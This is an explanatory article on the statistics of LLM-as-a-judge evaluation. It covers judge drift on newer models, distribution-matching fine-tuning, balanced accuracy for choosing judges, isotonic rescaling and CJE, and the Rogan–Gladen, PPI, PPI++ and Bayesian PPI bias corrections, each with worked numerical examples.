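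A judge trained this way learns from the outputs of particular models, but evaluators soon want to grade newer ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. It used answers to Olympiad-style mathematics problems from four weaker models, which got 17% to 26% of the problems right, and five stronger ones, which got 42% to 50% right. The judge compared two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. The labels came from known solutions, so human disagreement did not affect them. The study trained three small models as judges, using SFT, DPO or both, on either the weaker or the stronger models' answers.

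| Comparison | Change in accuracy across the nine combinations of judge and method, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker models: grading stronger instead of weaker models | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Grading stronger models: training on stronger instead of weaker models | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judge trained on stronger models: grading weaker instead of stronger models | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| Grading weaker models: training on stronger instead of weaker models | −3.3 to +2.1 |

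Judges tended to do better when the answers they graded came from the same group of models as their training answers. Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, while eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those than on the weaker models' answers. The pattern therefore can't be explained only by strong models' answers being harder to grade, for example because their mistakes may be subtler.

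Retraining on the stronger models' answers always improved judges' performance on those answers, and usually did little harm to their performance on the weaker models' answers. Developers can also continue training an existing judge instead of starting over. When Singh and colleagues continued training the DPO judges from the weaker models' answers on the stronger models' answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on the stronger models' answers, and the third remained 3.3 points behind.

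The judges lost more accuracy from new questions than from new models. Of the 18 judges, 17 were less accurate on questions absent from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on, by up to 10.2 points. An evaluator should therefore hold back whole questions for the final check, not just some of the answers to each one. Training the judge on a benchmark's questions helps if those questions never change, but its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on other questions.

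The study treats weak models as old and strong ones as new, although the two groups overlap in release date and the strong group includes larger models. The newest model in the study dates from March 2025. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the sizes may differ for current judges.

### Training on the spread of human ratings

Most fine-tuning uses one label per output, usually the majority vote. This discards the disagreement between raters, which Guerdan and colleagues showed can be legitimate. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the judge to reproduce the full distribution of votes.

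Suppose five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, and three say "yes", two say "can't tell" and none says "no". The target is the distribution p = (0.6, 0.4, 0). Before giving its verdict, a language model assigns a probability to each answer, and these probabilities form a second distribution, q. A judge with q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and one with q = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) both match the majority by choosing "yes". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is 1.18 for the overconfident judge and 0.05 for the other, where 0 is a perfect match.

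The training minimises

α × KL(p, q) + (1 − α) × CE(r, q)

where r is the majority label and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. An α of about 0.8 worked best. Five votes are also a rough guide to what a larger group would think. If 70% of all raters would say "yes", the share among five has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. To keep the judge from learning this noise, the method moves p a limited distance in whichever direction fits the judge worst, and trains on the altered version.

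The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets: SNLI (how two sentences relate), SummEval (ratings of summaries), and MT-Bench (preferences). Each cell gives the KL divergence, followed by how often the judge's top choice matched the most common human label.

| Judge | SNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 2.08; 83.1% | 4.94; 22.7% | 3.36; 62.0% |
| Tuned on the majority label | 0.72; 92.6% | 0.74; 45.8% | 0.83; 63.0% |
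| Tuned on the spread | 0.31; 93.0% | 0.52; 46.6% | 0.68; 63.6% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 1.75; 85.5% | 2.82; 35.2% | 2.48; 68.5% |

Either kind of tuning accounts for most of the improvement. Using the spread brings the judge's probabilities closer to people's votes but adds less than one point of accuracy, so it mainly helps evaluators who will use the probabilities, for example to find outputs on which people would disagree. On MT-Bench, where some comparisons have only one human vote, neither kind of tuning made the small model as accurate as GPT-4o.

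The method needs several labels per output, but Chen and colleagues note that most existing datasets have only one. It also learns from forced votes, so it picks up the arbitrary way those votes break ties.

### Choosing between judges when most outputs pass

Tuning produces several candidate judges. Choosing the one that agrees most often with the human labels works badly when most outputs are good. Suppose people pass 900 of 1,000 outputs and fail the other 100. A judge that passes everything agrees with 900 labels but misses every failure. It would still be chosen over a judge with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, which agrees with fewer labels.

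| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge that discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| F1 for finding good outputs | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1 for finding bad outputs | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.68 |

Raw agreement favours a judge that never flags a bad output. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that most of the LLM judges it tested had high sensitivity and low specificity, so they approved nearly everything.

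F1 leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether the evaluator is looking for good outputs or bad ones. Chrome for Developers mostly avoids this problem by treating a fail as the event to detect, but F1 also changes with the share of bad outputs. If half of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the discriminating judge's F1 for finding them would rise from 0.56 to 0.83 with no change in the judge, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.84.

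Collot and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on the mix of labels, doesn't change if the two labels swap names, and gives equal weight to errors on each. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J both meet these conditions, and they always rank judges in the same order because balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because people find a scale from 0 to 1 more familiar.

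A judge with a higher J also shrinks the differences between models less. Collot and colleagues checked how much this matters by simulating 100,000 choices between three judges. In each choice, the best judge was the one that ranked five models most accurately.

| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
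| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Raw agreement | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. An evaluator choosing between three reasonable judges would probably see different gaps. The disadvantage of raw agreement grew as bad outputs became rarer, consistent with the worked example.

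Even with a better measure such as J, a difference between two judges can come from sampling error. Collot and colleagues call Judge A better than Judge B in an example where A has a J of 0.225 and B has a J of 0.20. Of the 1,000 outputs in the example, 200 were violations, and Judge A caught 50 of them while Judge B caught 40. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference in J is about 0.04, so the difference of 0.025 could easily be due to chance.

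Balanced accuracy is also the wrong criterion when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Chrome for Developers wants its toxicity judge to catch every toxic motto, even if it also flags some harmless ones, and would choose a judge by that standard. The discriminating judge in the table would flag 188 outputs, 108 of them good. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a person reviews the flagged outputs, but not if the system deletes them.

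If a judge returns a score instead of a verdict, the evaluator also has to choose a threshold, the score at which an output passes. Collot and colleagues advise picking the threshold with the highest Youden's J, using labels separate from those used to evaluate the final judge.

Judges can also be combined, but the usual majority vote does little to correct judges that pass too many bad outputs. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.40, and make independent errors. J is 0.37 for one judge and 0.35 for the majority vote, which catches a bad output only if at least two judges flag it. Failing an output whenever any judge flags it raises J to 0.70. AICET likewise found that majority voting helped only slightly and that letting a minority of judges veto an output was much more robust. Real judges share many errors, so the gain from a veto will usually be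 smaller than in this example.

### Rescaling scores with paired labels

A judge that separates good outputs from bad ones can still use its scale differently from people. The methods described earlier match only the overall distribution of scores. Regression instead predicts the human label from the judge's score, using outputs that have both.

Suppose a judge has scored 200 outputs from 1 to 5, with 40 at each score, and people have passed or failed each one.

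| Judge's score | Passed by people | Human pass rate | Straight-line prediction | Isotonic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 14 of 40 | 0.35 | 0.265 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 12 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.635 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A straight-line fit adds the same amount, here 0.185, for each extra point on the judge's scale. The data don't follow a straight line well, so the fit is 0.15 too high at a judge score of 3 and 0.08 too low at 5.

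Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower pass rate. It goes through the scores in order and merges neighbours that break this rule. Here the pass rate falls from 0.35 at score 2 to 0.30 at score 3, so the method pools their 80 outputs, of which 26 passed, and gives both scores 26/80 = 0.325. This lies between the neighbouring scores' pass rates of 0.10 and 0.60, so no further merging is needed. If the two scores had different numbers of outputs, the one with more would have more weight in the pooled rate. The fall from 14 passes to 12 is small enough to be chance, and pooling prevents it from being built into the calibration as a real feature of the judge.

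The evaluator can now apply the table to outputs that only the judge has graded. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 new outputs and gives 50 of them a 1, 100 a 2, 150 a 3, 400 a 4 and 300 a 5. Converting the scores to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 gives an average of 0.70. Replacing each score with its isotonic value gives 0.60.

Isotonic regression can reverse the order of two models' average scores, even though it never reverses the order of two outputs. If one model's outputs all score 3 and another's are split evenly between 1 and 4, the models average 3 and 2.5. After rescaling, they average 0.325 and 0.35, which puts the second model ahead.

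Regression can also use more than a single score. LLM-Rubric (2024) asks a judge several questions about each output and trains a small neural network to predict people's ratings from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible answers. Quantitative LLM Judges (2025) predicts human ratings from the judge's written assessment and score. The extra information can separate outputs that received the same score for different reasons, but a model with more inputs needs more labels to fit reliably.

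### What rescaling guarantees

On the labelled outputs, isotonic regression makes the rescaled scores match the average human label within each score or merged group of scores, and therefore overall. In the example, both average 0.45. On new outputs from the same population, the averages will differ only because of sampling error or because the regression merged scores whose true pass rates differ.

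That guarantee does not cover single outputs. All 40 outputs with a score of 4 receive a rescaled score of 0.60, although people passed 24 of them and failed 16. Passing everything above 0.5 would get those 16 wrong, as it would have without rescaling.

The averages can also be wrong for a model whose outputs are much better or worse than the labelled ones. For example, the judge in the first section has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of the labelled outputs are good, rescaling turns a pass into 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and a fail into 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. If 90% of a new model's outputs are good, the judge passes 84% of all the model's outputs. The rescaled average is then 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.65, which is much further from the true 0.9 than the raw score of 0.84.

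Rescaling assumes that outputs with the same score are equally likely to be good, whichever model wrote them. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. If they are, the correction would recover 0.90 here. Determining which assumption is closer to the truth requires labels on the new model's outputs.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested isotonic rescaling on a large scale. Its method, CJE, fits an isotonic regression on a small labelled sample from one system and applies it to the judge's scores for other systems. A second version accounts for bias towards long answers. It predicts the label from the score and the response length, then ranks the outputs by that prediction and applies isotonic regression to the ranks.

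The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano, the judge, scored every response from 0 to 100. The "labels" were scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The experiment varied the number of prompts and the share of responses with labels, and repeated each setting 50 times.

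| Method | Typical error (0 to 1 scale) | Pairs of systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Isotonic rescaling | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Rescaling with response length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

The error figures exclude the misleading system, but the rankings include it. Rescaling removed almost three quarters of the error in the estimated averages but improved the rankings by 1 to 4 points, because the raw scores already ranked most pairs correctly. When all the prompts were used and 5% of them (about 250) had labels, the version that used length ranked 99% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that evaluating all five systems this way cost 14 times less than having GPT-5 score everything, and that evaluating a single system cost 8.8 times less.

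Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained GPT-5's average. Intervals around the rescaled averages contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time when calculated as if the regression were exact, because a small labelled sample leaves the regression uncertain. Refitting the regression on many resamples of the data and correcting for its remaining error on the labelled outputs raised this coverage to about 95%.

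For the misleading system, the rescaled scores were 0.31 too high. Its true average was about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others, so its outputs were much worse than those used for the regression. CJE detects such cases by comparing the rescaled scores with a few labels from each new system, and doesn't report an average if they differ too much.

An important limitation of the experiment is that no person labelled anything. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano come from the same company and received the same grading prompt. The results show that rescaling can make a cheap judge predict the average scores of an expensive one, but people's scores may be harder to predict. The documentation for the *CJE* software describes the experiment as a comparison with a reference model, not as human validation.

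Landesberg and Narayan also compared rescaling with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The typical error was 0.004 for rescaling and 0.061 for the correction. The judge's J averaged only 0.41, which magnifies errors in the correction, and turning its scores into verdicts discarded information. Rescaling became biased when the labelled sample had a different mix of preferences from the test set. People preferred the first answer in about 51% of the test pairs. When that share was 30% in the labelled sample, rescaling's estimate was 14 points too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

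### Rescaling towards real outcomes

CJE works with any measured outcome on a bounded scale, not just opinions. Landesberg and Narayan tried it on programming problems, where the outcome was whether the code passed its unit tests. GPT-4o-mini estimated each program's chance of passing. They fitted the regression on programs GPT-4o wrote with a standard prompt, then used it to estimate pass rates for GPT-4o with two other prompts.

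| Programs with test results | Error, raw judge scores | Error, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 974 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

Rescaling was less useful than these figures suggest, because the three versions of GPT-4o had almost the same pass rate, 87.2% to 87.4%. An evaluator could have ignored the judge, measured the standard version's pass rate and assumed the others matched it. With 97 results, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.034, practically the same as the error after rescaling.

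Results for the other two systems in the experiment support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's own programs passed 80.9% of the time, and the rescaled estimate was 6.5 points too high. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this error to the model judging its own work. But GPT-4o's pass rate was also exactly 6.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, so both models received the same estimate after rescaling. The other system, which was told to write faulty code, passed 56.0% of the time. That was 31.4 points below GPT-4o, but the rescaled estimate was 28 points too high, which hid most of the difference. Landesberg and Narayan report a J of only 0.05 for this judge on code, and rescaling can't add information that the scores lack.

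The software's documentation describes one test on 29,511 records from HealthBench, in which physicians had decided whether a response to a health question met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, an earlier description of the software, reports that the two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories of criteria. After rescaling with 5% of the physicians' labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the overall result.

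Rescaling clearly removed most of the judges' bias, although the test was a single run on existing labels. The test doesn't show that the judges were needed, because the physicians' labels alone would have given an estimate about as accurate. Five per cent of the records is almost 1,500 labels, and if the records were independent, the average of those labels would have a standard error of at most 1.3 points.

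## How can a small labelled sample correct an average score?

An evaluator who has human labels for some outputs can ignore the judge and report the average of the labels. In the HealthBench test, that would have worked about as well as rescaling the judge's scores. Using the judge is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise without bringing back the bias of the raw score. The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference (PPI) both remove the bias, but they differ greatly in precision.

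To check the judge from the first section, people label 200 randomly drawn outputs from a model, 100 as good and 100 as bad. The judge passes 90 of the good outputs and 30 of the bad ones. It then grades 10,000 more outputs from the same model and passes 62% of them. The labels alone give an estimate of 0.50 for the share of good outputs, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.035 and a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.57. The interval around the raw judge score, 0.61 to 0.63, is much narrower but lies entirely above that range.

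### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The judge's expected pass rate is p = J·θ + (1 − q0), where θ is the true pass rate, q0 is the specificity and J is Youden's J. Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by J, which equals q0 + q1 − 1, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, this is (0.62 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.32/0.6 = 0.533. A judge with these error rates would pass 30% of the outputs if they were all bad and 90% if they were all good. The observed 62% is 53% of the way from 30% to 90%.

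Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical screening in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test set and the calibration set. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

where n is the number of test outputs, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of labelled bad and good outputs. In the example, the terms in the square brackets are 0.000024, 0.000457 and 0.000256. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.00205, so the standard error is 0.045. Nearly all of this comes from the 200 labels. If the evaluator somehow knew the judge's error rates exactly, the standard error would be only 0.008.

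To make the interval more reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each group of labelled outputs, make a similar adjustment to the test set, and shift the interval's centre slightly. In the example, their interval runs from 0.44 to 0.62. This is wider than the interval from the labels alone, even though the evaluator has also paid for more than 10,000 judge verdicts.

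The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge had passed only 25% of the test outputs, the estimate would be −0.08, because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 should pass about 30% even when every output is bad. Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

### Prediction-powered inference

PPI doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled outputs, and then adjusts the judge's average on the test set by that amount:

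estimate = judge's test average + (human average − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

In the example, this is 0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few real measurements. For an average, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics. Chaganty and colleagues had already applied a related technique, control variates, to language evaluation in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). They combined human ratings with the automatic metrics of the time, such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. In their examples, an evaluator could reach the same precision with 3% to 14% fewer human ratings (a data efficiency of 1.03 to 1.16).

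The variance of the PPI estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + Var(judge − human)/m

where m is the number of labelled outputs. In the example, the judge's verdict minus the human label is +1 for the 30 bad outputs that the judge passed, −1 for the 10 good outputs that it failed, and 0 for the other 160. These differences have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.19. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.2356/10,000 + 0.19/200 = 0.00097, which gives a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58. PPI is more precise than the labels alone here because the differences vary less than the labels themselves, whose variance is 0.25.

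The interval is valid in large samples, however inaccurate the judge is, if the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the test outputs and the developer has not used them to tune the judge. If the developer has tuned the judge on them, the correction will be too small.

The results would also be wrong if the evaluator had deliberately collected 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones. The human average would then be 0.50 however good the model was. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still work, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. But it requires those rates to be the same in the test set, and they may not be if the model or the data change.

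### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

The PPI estimate can also be written as 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.60), the human average plus the difference between the judge's pass rates on the test set and the labelled sample. The slightly higher pass rate on the test set suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of good outputs. But the judge's mistakes also vary by chance, so adding the whole difference overcorrects.

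Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add only a fraction of it, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's test average − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 0 gives the human average, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, so the evaluator is free to pick the value that makes it most precise. Its variance is

[Var(human) − 2λ·Cov + λ²·Var(judge)]/m + λ²·Var(judge)/n

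where Cov is the covariance between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. This is a quadratic in λ, with its minimum at

λ = Cov / [(1 + m/n)·Var(judge)]

In the example, people and the judge both pass the same 45% of the labelled outputs. If their verdicts were unrelated, this overlap would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives λ = 0.15/0.24 = 0.625. Dividing by 1 + m/n, which is 1.02, would lower λ to 0.613 but change the estimate by less than 0.001. With λ = 0.625, the estimate is 0.50 + 0.625 × 0.02, or about 0.513, and the standard error is 0.028.

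Of the 120 labelled outputs that the judge passed, 90 (75%) are good, and of the 80 it failed, 10 (12.5%) are good. Each extra pass in place of a fail therefore raises the expected number of good outputs by 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, the value used above. Replacing each verdict in the test set with the matching rate, as isotonic regression would do, and then averaging gives the same answer, 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.125 = 0.5125.

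The Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form, with λ equal to 1/J. In the example, it is 0.50 + 0.02/0.6 = 0.533, so the four estimates differ only in the value of λ by which they multiply the two extra points.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.028 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.520 | 0.031 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
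| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.533 | 0.045 | 0.44 to 0.62 |

For pass/fail verdicts, the best λ is at most the difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, the weight PPI uses. Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is at least 1 for any judge better than chance, so it overshoots the best weight by at least as much as PPI does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for large random samples, Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI's variance is never smaller than that of PPI++ with the best λ. For pass/fail verdicts, this version of PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can reach without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make the observed data most probable, reaches the same limit.

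### What happens when the judge is poor

Suppose that half of a model's outputs are good and that each of four judges passes 60% of them. All four raw scores are 10 points too high, but the judges differ in how well they separate good outputs from bad ones. The table gives the standard errors for 200 randomly chosen labelled outputs and 10,000 test outputs. Using the labels alone would give a standard error of 0.035 in every row.

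| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.111 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.348 |

The second row is the judge from the example. Its Rogan–Gladen figure is 0.046 instead of 0.045 because the table uses a true rate of 0.50 and the example used the estimate of 0.533.

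As J falls, the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the labels shrinks in proportion. The best λ shrinks too, which moves the PPI++ estimate back toward the human average. Plain PPI keeps λ at 1, so a poor judge only adds noise. In the Rogan–Gladen correction, the weight grows as the judge gets worse, from 1.25 in the first row to 10 in the last. At that weight, a chance difference of 2 points between the two sets of outputs moves the estimate by 20 points.

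The evaluator also has to estimate J, which adds more error. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the estimate of J for the last judge has a standard error of about 0.07. If the true value is 0.1, the estimate could easily be 0.03, which would more than triple the weight, or even negative. The standard error of 0.348 is therefore only a rough guide to how far off the correction could be.

In the third row, the raw score is off by 0.10, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 0.111. The corrected estimate is right on average and usually closer to the truth than the raw score, but its larger errors give it a higher mean squared error (0.0123 against 0.0100). Fiedler notes that Greiner described this problem in 2003 in work on disease testing, and that PPI++ degrades more gradually as judges get worse.

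When a random labelled sample is available, the Rogan–Gladen correction may be no more precise than the labels alone, even with a fairly good judge. If half the outputs are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none met their general version of this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

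### Tests on simulated data and real votes

Lee and colleagues also tested their corrected intervals in the simulation from the first section, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labels, split equally between good and bad. The intervals contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates tested.

They then estimated the win rates of six older models, from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and Chatbot Arena votes as the ground truth. They repeated this over 100 random splits, each time using 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set. The correction reduced the average error to near zero for all six models.

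| Model | How often the 95% interval contained the true win rate | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 0.178 |
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 0.193 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.210 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 0.256 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 0.262 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 0.267 |

The intervals are valid but can be too wide to distinguish a clearly weaker model from a clearly stronger one. For example, an interval of length 0.26 centred on 0.50 runs from 0.37 to 0.63.

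*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the methods directly. Its simulated judges have sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8 and score 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 have labels. The intervals from every correction contained the true rate about as often as they should, or more often in the case of Rogan–Gladen. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both were at their lowest, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With only about 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased, because a sample that small can contain just two or three good outputs for estimating sensitivity.

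PPI++ improves on PPI more in these simulations than in the 200-label example, where its standard error is only about 10% smaller. Most of the simulated judges are worse than the example's judge, and PPI++ improves on PPI most when the judge's scores should get little weight.

The same paper uses Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 in a sample of the data. In each of 1,000 random splits, 10% of the votes served as labels. The table gives the average widths of the 90% intervals.

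| Method | Width of 90% interval | Coverage of the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 | Close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 1 is almost useless, even though it always contains the true win rate. The raw score's intervals were narrow, but for both judges on the pair with Qwen3-235B, they never contained the true win rate.

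The paper doesn't compare these widths with those from the labels alone. Each split had only 41 to 49 labels, and the ordinary formula gives 90% intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide at that size. PPI++ was the best of the corrections, but it was therefore no more precise than using the labels alone. With J below 0.5, the judges' scores could add little information, and estimating λ from so few labels adds error.

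### Scores with more than two values

PPI and PPI++ work unchanged for ratings, because their formulas use only averages, variances and a covariance. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, the evaluator has to replace sensitivity and specificity with a table showing, for each human rating, how often the judge gives each possible rating. The evaluator then inverts this table and applies it to the judge's distribution of ratings to estimate the human distribution.

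Lee and colleagues simulated this correction with 1,000 papers on a six-point conference scale and a judge that overused the middle ratings. In the simulation, 250 papers were truly "weak accept". The judge's ratings gave 312 on average, and the corrected estimate was 265. For "strong reject", the true number was 50, the judge's ratings gave 40, and the corrected estimate was 54. The correction removed most of the bias but made the estimates more variable, especially in the middle of the scale. A six-point scale has 30 separate error rates to estimate, and a calibration set of 200 papers has few examples of the rarer ratings.

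PPI++ may no longer be the most precise method when the scores are ratings. It multiplies every judge score by the same λ, which works well only if human ratings rise in a straight line with the judge's. In simulations with a three-point judge, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* varied how far the true scores were from a straight line. In the most extreme case, outputs the judge rated 1, 2 and 3 had average true scores of 1, 2 and 9.

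All the corrected intervals were valid, but the narrowest came from estimating the average human score separately for each judge score or fitting a flexible curve. The evaluator replaces each judge score with the predicted human score, averages the predictions, and adds their average error on the labelled outputs. This combines the rescaling from the previous section with PPI. The rescaling makes the estimate more precise, and the added error term removes bias if the fitted curve is wrong.

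### Very small labelled samples

The optimal λ depends on the whole population, so the evaluator has to estimate it from the labelled sample. In the example, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.05 with 200 labels and about 0.17 with 20. With only 20 labels, the evaluator could plausibly end up with any λ from 0.3 to nearly 1. The usual interval for PPI++ ignores this uncertainty, which becomes negligible only in large samples.

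Arawjo (2026) proposes a partial remedy in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The method pulls the estimated λ towards a more stable target, also calculated from the labelled data, and allows for the uncertainty in λ. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo chose this limit by judgement, based loosely on simulations and on an earlier finding that PPI does badly with very few labels, so 15 labels don't guarantee a useful result.

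Arawjo also suggests checking the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, ρ², before using the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. These thresholds are easier to interpret alongside the formula for the variance of PPI++ with the best λ:

variance = (variance of the human average) × [1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)]

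In the example, ρ² is 0.15²/(0.25 × 0.24) = 0.375, just under Arawjo's threshold. Using the judge lowers the variance by 37% and the standard error by about a fifth. A judge with a ρ² of 0.2 would lower the standard error by at most 11%, and errors in λ could easily cancel that gain in a small sample.

Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated using raw judge scores to test for differences between systems. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic preference for one system looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial" agreement with people produced a highly significant but false result. To prevent such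 errors, evalstats includes PPI versions of nine common significance tests.

### Bayesian PPI

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the variance formulas with simulation. The evaluator starts with weak priors (initial assumptions that favour no particular answer) and updates them with the data. A computer then draws 10,000 plausible values for each unknown quantity, calculates the estimate from each set of values, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates.

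In the 200-label example, the unknown quantities could be the share of outputs the judge passes, the share of passed outputs that are good, and the share of failed outputs that are good. The resulting interval is about 0.46 to 0.57, the same as for PPI++. Hofer and colleagues also found that the Bayesian version of plain PPI gives almost the same intervals as the usual formula, so the priors have almost no effect on the result.

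This lets an evaluator design a new estimate without working out its variance. For example, a judge might answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", which have no natural numerical values. The evaluator can estimate the share of good outputs for each answer, then average those shares, weighted by how often the judge gives each answer. Hofer and colleagues call this a chain-rule estimate and report that it improves substantially on plain PPI for judges that choose from a few fixed answers. For pass/fail judges, tuned PPI++ is already about as precise, so the chain-rule estimate helps most when the judge has three or more possible answers.

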